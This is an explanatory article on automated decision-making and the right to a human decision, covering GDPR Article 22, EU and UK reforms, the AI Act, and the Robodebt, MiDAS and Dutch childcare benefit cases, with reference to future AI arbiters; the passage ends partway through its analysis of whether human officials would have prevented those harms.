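# Automated adjudication, the right to a human decision, and what they imply for AI arbiters

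## What is a right to a human decision?

A right to a human decision is a person's claim to have a human, not a machine alone, decide a matter that seriously affects them, such as a welfare payment, a loan, a prison sentence or a lawsuit. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) traces European versions of the claim to a French law of 1978. The best known today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The early versions had little practical effect. Since then, governments have handed many routine decisions to software, and engineers have built AI systems that look capable of adjudication. To adjudicate is to settle a particular case by applying standards to its facts, with a result that binds those concerned.

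The case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian state of Telangana, shows why the claim needs to be defined carefully. In *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana*, Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024) investigated the state's use of Samagra Vedika, which, according to Amnesty International (2024), pools data about each person from many sources to assess who qualifies for welfare. Bee's husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, but the system linked him to another man, Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and the authorities refused the family subsidised food. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead* adds that Bee had waited more than seven years for her rations, and that when officials accepted the error, they gave another reason for refusing her.

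Suppose Bee demands that a human decide. What is she asking for, given that humans had already handled her case? In an article also published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Tapasya and colleagues explain that officials had to look up the system's result before deciding, and could then follow it or give reasons and evidence for departing from it. The rules still required a physical check, but according to The Hans India's *Hyderabad ration card applicants cry foul over rejection*, a fact-finding team from two Indian civil-society groups found that officials had rejected applications without one.

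At least four different demands go by the same name:

- A human decides first. An official or a judge considers the case and reaches the result, perhaps with advice from a machine. Huq treats the American right to a jury trial in criminal cases as a right of this sort, although nobody had machines in mind when they wrote it.
- A human approves. The machine produces a result, and nothing happens until a person signs it off. Engineers and lawyers call this a human in the loop.
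- A human reviews afterwards. The machine's result takes effect, and someone who objects can have a person reconsider it. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in 2019 would have let people request this for automated decisions that put their privacy at risk.
- A human designed and authorized the system. People wrote the rules, a body with the power to do so adopted them, and the machine does the rest.

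Telangana's procedure promised human approval, but this did little to help Bee. Others in the state got human review, but years late. The Supreme Court of India (2022) heard a petitioner's complaint that the state had cancelled 1.9 million ration cards without giving the holders a hearing. The judges told the authorities to verify all the cards in the field, as Deccan Herald reported in *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000, and the court's order gives the figure as 19 lakh rather than 21).

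Approval can also work. Huq begins with a story, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because of a faulty automated background check until one conscientious person looked into it. A summary of the Eighth Circuit's *Catherine Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), the appeal in her suit against the screening company, gives a milder version, in which housing staff went through the report with Taylor, cleared up the confusion in five to ten minutes and approved her application that day. The database was wrong about both Taylor and Bee, but their cases differed in what the official at the desk did about the error.

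Latvia chose the last two items on the list and dropped the first two. On 21 May 2026 its parliament passed amendments under which courts rule on simple, documented debts of up to €15,000 with no judge assessing the individual case, according to the Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026). The debtor has 30 days to object, up from 14, and a court can correct errors on its own initiative or at a party's request. A debtor can therefore truthfully be told that humans authorized the procedure and that a human will look at any mistake. Whether that satisfies a right to a human decision depends on which right is meant.

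Advocates of the right differ on this too, sometimes without noticing. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, Farooqui argues for a right to have final judicial decisions "made or superintended" by human judges, and "superintended" allows a good deal of automation. He cites two allies whose positions differ. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe would forbid a judge to delegate even part of a decision to an AI tool, while the UN Special Rapporteur Margaret Satterthwaite says a fair tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Requiring access is much weaker than banning delegation, and a good appeal procedure might be enough to provide it.

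### Why the argument is about timing

Huq shows that asking whether a human was involved is a useless test, because humans shape every machine decision. Engineers choose the type of model and, if it is a neural network, how many layers it has and how they connect. Someone selects the training data, which usually record what other people did and reflect their prejudices. Others label examples, adjust the settings and keep the data centres running. If the right required only that some person had a part in the outcome, every system in use would already satisfy it, and the right would have no effect.

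So Huq reads the right as a demand that a human exercise some of the judgment after the machine has encountered and classified a particular person. He compares this timing to the legal distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance ("no faster than 50 kilometres an hour"), while a judge gives a standard its content afterwards ("with reasonable care").

Huq asks why a human who acts today should count for more than the human who designed the system last year. Bee's case suggests one answer. The people who built Samagra Vedika could decide that car owners should not get subsidised food, but they had no way to know that the database would wrongly list a rickshaw puller as the owner of somebody else's car. A person who reviews the case later can find that out. But this supports only as much human involvement as it takes to catch such errors, and a second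 machine with better records might also catch them. Huq finds no general justification for the right. He also points out that nobody has settled whether the human reviewer should reconsider the whole decision on its merits or only confirm that the procedure ran properly.

Huq also limited his premise to the present, writing that purely machine decisions were out of reach "for now". As other systems do more of the work of designing a system, the human role at its origin becomes less reassuring.

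### Three kinds of machine

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating all automated systems as alike. The simplest kind follows fixed rules that people wrote. Latvia's debt procedure appears to be of this kind. The court administration's notice, Tiesu administrācija's *Par automatizācijas procesu saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā*, doesn't mention neural networks, although bb.lv's *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026), a Russian-language news report, said they had taken over debt collection. The debtor picks one of four replies (I owe it all, I owe nothing, I have paid, I owe part), and the court's information system generates the decision from the reply and certifies it with an electronic seal. The Saeima justified this on the grounds that judges in these cases already applied criteria that the law spells out.

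Statistical prediction derives its rule from past cases instead of having a person write it. An algorithm takes many cases, each with known features x and a known outcome y, and searches for a function f such that f(x) comes close to y. Officials then apply f to new people. The function captures correlation, not causation. The method needs many past cases and something measurable to predict, so Huq confines it to high-volume work such as bail, welfare screening and fraud detection, and excludes complex trials. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score of this kind in sentencing but warned that, because it rested on group data, it could identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The court ruled that the score could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community.

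Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. They can read a pleading, weigh a moral question in writing and draft a judgment with reasons. They can also make things up. In 2026 a Tallinn court fined ten plaintiffs whose challenge to a logging permit included AI-generated references to nonexistent forestry researchers (ERR News, *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*).

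An argument that succeeds against one of these systems can fail completely against another. The complaint that machines give no reasons has force against a risk score but almost none against the Latvian procedure, which can print the rule and the debtor's answer. A language model gives plenty of reasons, so the complaint has to be that they may be false or may have had nothing to do with the result. Similarly, when Huq claimed in 2020 that machine learning cannot resolve ethical questions, he was describing a technical limit of prediction tools, which had no ethical quantity to predict. A language model will answer an ethical question at length, so that limit no longer settles whether anyone should be bound by the answer.

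The case for automation has the same problem. Latvia can safely automate undisputed invoices, but that is no evidence that a language model should decide contested ones.

### Being right, being accepted, and having the right

A decision-maker's accuracy, public acceptance and legitimacy are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often it gets the correct result. Public acceptance is whether people go along with it or believe in it. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, and it normally depends on authorization, meaning that those entitled to grant the power to decide have done so.

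Flint, Michigan, shows how accuracy, popularity and legitimacy can differ. The city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018, as Huq recounts, the city gave it up under community pressure and went back to human choices, which found bad pipes at a far lower rate. The change did not affect legitimacy, because the city government had the authority to decide where to dig with or without the tool. If the tool's makers had begun issuing digging orders themselves, they would have been just as accurate but would have had no right to do it.

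Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows sociologists in using "legitimacy" differently, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightfully exercised. His main point can still be restated in the terms used here. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy, and he treats social media as a preview. The platforms gave far more people a way to speak, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. It helps to have a separate word for the belief that someone has authority, because that belief can be mistaken. People have believed in usurpers and defied lawful courts.

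### How the robot judge became news

Headlines about AI judges predate chatbots built on large language models. In 2016 the *Guardian* announced an "artificial intelligence 'judge'" from University College London. The researchers had built a program to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and one of them told the paper he did not see AI replacing judges. The law professor Eugene Volokh made a serious case for an AI judge in a 2019 article, "Chief Justice Robots".

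The most widely repeated story came from Estonia. On 25 March 2019, *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* (2019), in the magazine Wired, profiled Ott Velsberg, the country's 28-year-old chief data officer. Within days, the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated that the justice ministry had officially asked him to design a robot judge. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* also reported that it would decide claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. The Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* later said that Estonia had "developed and piloted" the software.

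In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), published on 16 February, the Estonian Ministry of Justice calls the Wired article misleading and says that the Estonian public sector had no such project "or even an ambition" for one. The denial came almost three years late, and the ministry had an interest in how the story looked, but it was also the body that had supposedly commissioned the AI judge. As the statement describes, Estonia did plan to automate its order-for-payment procedure, a simple process for recovering debts that court officials run from a single department and that accounts for about half of all civil cases. Otherwise it was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and to remove names from published decisions. In 2026 the chair of the Tallinn Administrative Court told ERR News that Estonian courts do not use AI to draft decisions. Neighbouring Latvia later automated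 court rulings in full, for much the same kind of uncontested debt that Estonia had planned to cover.

An AI arbiter is an AI system that makes binding rulings on disputed questions instead of advising the people concerned. The question may concern something as small as an unpaid invoice, or be so large that the ruling would bind most people alive and their descendants.

People look to courts for a precedent because courts already manage the difficult task of binding people who still disagree with a ruling. Lawyers have spent centuries working on who may appoint a judge, what the judge must hear, whether the loser is owed reasons and where the loser can appeal. The debate over robot judges has made them ask which of those requirements only a human can fulfil. The precedent is limited, though, because an ordinary judgment binds a few parties within a legal order that can overturn it, compensate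 for it or change the law, while a ruling over a whole civilization might have no such order around it.

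## What does Article 22 of the GDPR guarantee?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the European Union the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In practice, many people get a right to human review after an automated decision, which is much weaker than a right to have a human decide first.

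### From French courts to online credit

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under that law, a court could not base an assessment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of their personality, while government offices and private firms could use a profile as long as it wasn't the only basis for a decision. Rijo describes the limit on courts less strictly, as a ban on relying solely on automated processing. When the rule became European, the special treatment of courts disappeared and the weaker "solely" test applied to everybody.

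The European version began as Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, gave two reasons for it. In its first proposal in 1990, it argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose that chance when a powerful institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. In its amended proposal of 1992, it was concerned that human decision-makers may give software output too much weight because it looks objective, and abdicate their responsibility.

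The second worry is now called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It arises only when a human takes part in the decision. Yet the drafters limited the rule to decisions that rest "solely" on a machine, so read literally, it does not cover an official who relies too heavily on the machine, which is what they were worried about. Much of the later argument over Article 22 is an attempt to close this gap.

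Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive covered only processing meant to evaluate someone's personal qualities, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It had two exceptions, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, and some made Article 15 a ban while others made it a right that a person had to claim. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, binds organisations directly. Its Article 22 added a third exception for explicit consent, a minimum set of safeguards, and references to profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person.

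### What the rule covers

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and until 2023 it was unclear whether a score alone could be one. The word "solely" matters most in practice, because if a company can show that a human really weighed the case, the decision is AI-assisted and Article 22 doesn't apply.

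A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The GDPR's recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves.) Most online advertising does not affect people significantly enough to qualify.

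### When a machine may decide anyway

The contract exception covers decisions that are "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract with the person. On a loose reading, that includes almost every contract. In guidelines from 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities at the time, took a narrower view, under which an automated decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A bank can nearly always have an employee decide a loan, so on a strict reading the exception covers very little, unless the bank can show that the number of applications makes human decisions impractical.

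Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and an applicant who must either accept an automated decision or go without a loan may not have much choice. A bank has a stronger case that consent is valid if it offers a human decision as a real alternative.

The minimum safeguards (human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a way to contest the decision) apply only to the contract and consent exceptions. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the legislature chooses them. Latvia's statute on automated debt rulings, which allows 30 days to object, appears to be such a law. A separate EU directive covers police and criminal justice, and it requires even an authorising law to provide at least a right to human intervention.

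An organisation may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for a €10,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank asks a credit bureau about her. The bureau feeds her records into a model and returns a score s, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The bank's software refuses every applicant whose s is below a threshold t. Her score is below t, so she receives a refusal within a minute.

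On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, and an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, whom a lender had turned down. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

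The Court reasoned in part that "decision" is a broad word and that, on the German court's findings, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. It also reasoned that the opposite answer would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the bureau, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

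A credit bureau's score can count as the decision even when a clerk at the bank reads it and clicks "refuse". It does if the bank's clerks almost never lend to people with poor scores. If they often do, because they have looked at savings, a new job or a letter from the applicant, the score is only one piece of evidence.

The bank and the bureau then each need an exception. The bank will probably argue that the decision was necessary for the loan contract. This argument is harder for the bureau, which has no contract with the applicant. In the SCHUFA case, the Court left the German judges to decide whether a German statute on scoring could serve as the authorising law.

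The applicant can also ask for the reasons under the GDPR's right of access, which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo describes this right as the way most people discover that a machine decided about them. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that, to meet that requirement, the company behind the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. A complicated formula is not enough. One acceptable method is to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

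A useful answer for the loan applicant might be that two late payments lowered her score the most, and that she would have passed the threshold without them. She can then check whether the late payments were hers. If the company claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs her interest in an answer against the company's interest in secrecy. Three months after the ruling, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide compliant information within four weeks.

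Finally, if the bank relied on contract or consent, she can ask for a human to review the refusal. The GDPR doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, or whether the reviewer must decide afresh. If the reviewer studies the file, listens to her and still refuses, Article 22 gives her nothing more. She can use other parts of the GDPR to have wrong data corrected, but Article 22 doesn't entitle her to a correct decision or a loan.

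### A ban, or a right that someone has to claim

Lawyers have read the "right not to be subject to" certain decisions in two ways. The wording suggests a right that people must claim for themselves, which would let the bank automate every refusal and wait to see who objects. The article can also be read as a ban with exceptions, and the bank would then need a valid exception before it automates any of these decisions.

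The wording of Article 22 supports reading it as a right that people must claim, as does its position in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights. There is also a practical argument for this reading, since many people would like an answer within a minute, and a right to object protects those who would not, without slowing down everyone else.

The Working Party took Article 22 to be a prohibition, and in the SCHUFA judgment the Court of Justice agreed, calling it a prohibition in principle that nobody needs to invoke individually. The exceptions make little sense if the article only gives people a right to object, because nobody would need to give explicit consent to something that is already lawful until they object. People also can't object unless they know that a machine decided, and often they don't.

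The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 as a prohibition in its 2026 decision against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were suspended. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the case, which concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had violated the prohibition and had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

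Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling yet. The company says that the fine is "disproportionate", that people now take part in these decisions, and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*).

### How much the human has to do

Under the Working Party's guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. If a company hires someone who approves every score, its decisions still count as solely automated.

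Uber had already lost on this point in a separate lawsuit that drivers brought in Amsterdam. The company argued that its staff examined suspected fraud before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found in 2023 that Uber had not shown its staff's role to be much more than symbolic.

Bismillah Bee's case would be a good test of Article 22 if she lived in the EU. Refusing her subsidised food plainly has a legal effect, and an official nominally made the decision. The state's rules let officials depart from the computer's result if they gave reasons. Under the guidelines, the question would be whether the official had really considered the evidence. The official refused her without the required physical check, which suggests they had not.

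This is hard to prove from the outside, though. It would be suspicious if reviewers never overruled the machine in thousands of cases, but a careful reviewer will also agree nearly every time with a machine that is usually right. So a regulator has to look at how long each case takes, what the reviewer can see, and what happens to employees who disagree. Whether reviewers change many outcomes is a separate, empirical question.

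This reading of "solely" partly addresses the Commission's 1992 concern, since an official who leaves the decision to the machine no longer counts as a human decision-maker. It doesn't cover an official who thinks hard about a case but still gives the machine's output too much weight.

### The attempt to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The relevant recital, as it appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), describes solely automated decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met", whereas the current article starts from a right not to be subject to them. The recital would also settle the argument about "necessary" in favour of companies, which could automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could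 have made it.

The change of tone matters less, since the exceptions would stay the same. The change to "necessary" would affect the loan applicant, who could no longer argue that the bank should have used a clerk. The Commission added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one, but that comparison does not include human decisions.

The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, and it has a point. A bank that offers instant loans today can't be sure that a court will find the automation necessary, and under the proposal the applicant could still ask for a human afterwards. But many important automated decisions involve a contract, so the prohibition would lose much of its reach in the private sector.

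The member states, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, at first seemed unwilling to accept the change to Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi concluded in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change appeared to be gone from the Council's February draft, and in *The Digital Omnibus* it welcomed this as a step in the right direction. The change seems to have returned in the Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The recital opens by restating the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it again provides that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent" an automated one.

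Drafts from May are weak evidence of the Council's final position. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* traces a different clause of the same package, on using personal data for AI. The Council kept that clause in February, reduced it to a recital in May and restored it as an article in September.

The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mainly describe changes concerning pseudonymised data, research, AI development, cookies and incident reporting. Article 22 is not among the main changes described, but this does not show whether the Council kept or dropped the May wording.

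The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects one in February 2027. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The political groups disagree about the whole package. According to the privacy group noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most of the centre-right favours looser digital rules, while the centre-left wants to keep the present ones. Article 22 applies as it stands until Parliament and Council agree on a text.

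### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant decisions by machine if they provide safeguards, and that the older, stricter rules still apply only to sensitive data.

A British bank therefore doesn't have to show that automating the loan decision was necessary, or get the applicant's consent. It must still tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she wants it. These safeguards also apply when a law authorises the automated decision, a case in which Article 22 guarantees less.

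The Act puts the test of "meaningful human involvement" into statute and lets a government minister make regulations on which cases meet it. A minister could therefore remove a whole class of decisions from the safeguards by deciding that a brief check is meaningful.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for the system and its operators before any particular person is refused anything. These requirements apply to a list of "high-risk" uses that includes credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to what the Act calls "automation bias", disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Unlike Article 22, these duties still apply when a human makes the final decision.

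The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete case. Tools for purely administrative work are exempt, so Estonia's software for removing names from judgments should be unaffected. Latvia's debt procedure probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

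The AI Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include automated judgment. Recital 61 comes close to a ban, stating that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that final decision-making must remain a human activity. A country that wanted to try automated judgment would face argument about how much weight the recital carries.

The high-risk duties aren't in force yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first applies to credit scoring and courts, and the second to AI built into regulated products.

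### One person at a time

Article 22 protects identifiable people against decisions about them as individuals. The bank's AI could instead have rewritten the lending policy, leaving human clerks to apply it conscientiously to each customer. It would then have affected far more people, but no customer could easily have pointed to a solely automated decision about them. An AI arbiter that settled a general question for everybody might fall outside the article for the same reason.

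The exceptions also fit such a case badly. The loan applicant can consent to a machine's decision only for herself, and when a ruling binds everyone, people who refuse consent have no separate human process to use instead. That leaves authorisation by law. A legislature that wanted an AI arbiter to decide a question could pass a statute making the arbiter's decisions lawful under Article 22, and choose the safeguards itself.

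In the EU, such a statute would still have to respect fundamental rights, and the Court of Justice has struck down EU legislation before, including on data retention. This also benefits the loan applicant, who has regulators, national courts and the Court of Justice to turn to beyond the bank's reviewer. The protection works only if all of them can overrule the machine.

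## What has happened when governments automated decisions?

Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands all used software to find people who had received too much public money. Together they wrongly pursued several hundred thousand people. The cases show how much damage automated administration can do and are probably the best evidence for a right to a human decision. But officials took part in many of the wrong decisions, and the harshest rule in the Dutch case came from officials and judges, not from software.

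### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It began in 2015 and covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Software compared the annual income the tax office had recorded for a person with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match, the government asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

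Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, and averaging turns this into 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 she spent on benefits.

How big a debt this creates depends on the benefit rules. Take a simplified rule under which the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. For a fortnightly income y above A$100, the benefit is

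b(y) = 600 − 0.5 × (y − 100), but never less than zero.

She received A$600 a fortnight, which was correct for someone with no income. The software calculates b(1,000) = A$150, so it finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming benefits for half the year, would have the same annual income on record and really would owe A$5,850. An annual total doesn't distinguish the two cases. In an article on Austaxpolicy, an expert who reported to the royal commission explains that averaging relied on earnings being stable all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and cuts the academic year in half.

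Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, put the amount collected at about A$751 million. Robodebt has no good error rate because the government refunded debts based on averaged income in bulk, without recalculating each one.

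The software worked as officials had specified. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging didn't fit the social security legislation, but Robodebt went ahead anyway. It also required recipients to show that they didn't owe a debt, when normally the department has to show that they do.

Independent review should have caught this, and in individual cases it did. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions that struck down averaging while the scheme carried on. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and each one settled only the case at hand. The department didn't appeal when it lost, so it never risked a precedent that would bind it in other cases. People who appealed could get their debts cancelled while others in the same position went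 on paying. The extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) also include damning comments on two watchdogs, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The government didn't concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient with an averaged debt.

### MiDAS

From October 2013, Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that its designers meant it to work without human oversight. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claims and employers' records and sent out questionnaires, and people who didn't answer could be found to have committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the amount overpaid, on top of repayment.

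The state later reviewed roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). MiDAS had decided more than 20,000 of the cases alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% for cases MiDAS had decided. That rate covers only findings of fraud, not all benefit claims.

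Staff had some involvement in the other 28,000 cases or so. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, about half the reversal rate for cases decided without staff. This doesn't establish that human involvement caused the difference, because the cases weren't assigned at random and the harder or more obvious ones may have gone to staff. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the person was innocent. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't.

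In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, which was the Robodebt mistake on a smaller scale. Someone who worked in October, lost the job and claimed benefits in December would appear to have worked in both months. This averaging led to thousands of fraud findings even when staff took part. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Notice failed as a safeguard in Michigan. A state audit in April 2016 found that the state's unemployment agency had not properly notified people that they were accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did manage to appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and in 2022 the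 state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on an estimate, and checks later whether they were entitled to it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax authority adopted in 2013 to choose whom to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new application a risk score. It used citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. When an application scored high, payments stopped at once and the file went to an official, who couldn't see what had produced the score.

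People did most of the work after that. Officials asked parents for more evidence, often refused to say what was missing, and could reclaim the whole allowance over a missing signature. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of constitutional experts, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. A family that couldn't document part of its own contribution had to repay the allowance for the whole year, in some cases about €30,000. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the country's highest administrative court sided with the tax authority until October 2019, when it reversed itself and held that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family.

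The 94% error rate that people quote for the Dutch case is for a label the tax authority gave people, not for its risk model. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence, and a later check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. The authority applied it by default, without verification, to alleged fraudsters who had to repay more than €3,000, a rule simple enough to apply by hand. People given the label lost the right to repay in instalments.

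The tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents on the assumption that 80% were "bad" and 20% "good". In one investigation of a childminding agency's customers, it stopped payments to entire groups and eventually found no fraud. In 2017 its chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. Parliament didn't see the full text until December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

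Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and 43,753 had been officially recognized as victims, with an average award of about €40,400, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The total budget was €11.3 billion. Money can't repair all of the harm. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), though it is hard to know how many would have stayed without the scandal.

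Even the number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without really being victims (summarized in English in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). Palmen rejected this claim in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that the tax authority's mailing records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Finding out would mean assessing every family again, which she refuses to do. I think her point about the records is fair, but it doesn't disprove NRC's figure, which remains untested.

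### Would a human have prevented it?

Imagine adding a conscientious official to each system and changing nothing else.

In Australia, an official ordered to average the woman's income would also have billed her A$5,850. The official could have helped her only with permission to phone her employer or to drop the claim for lack of evidence. The main faults were an unlawful formula and a reversed burden of proof, and automation let the department apply both to far more people.

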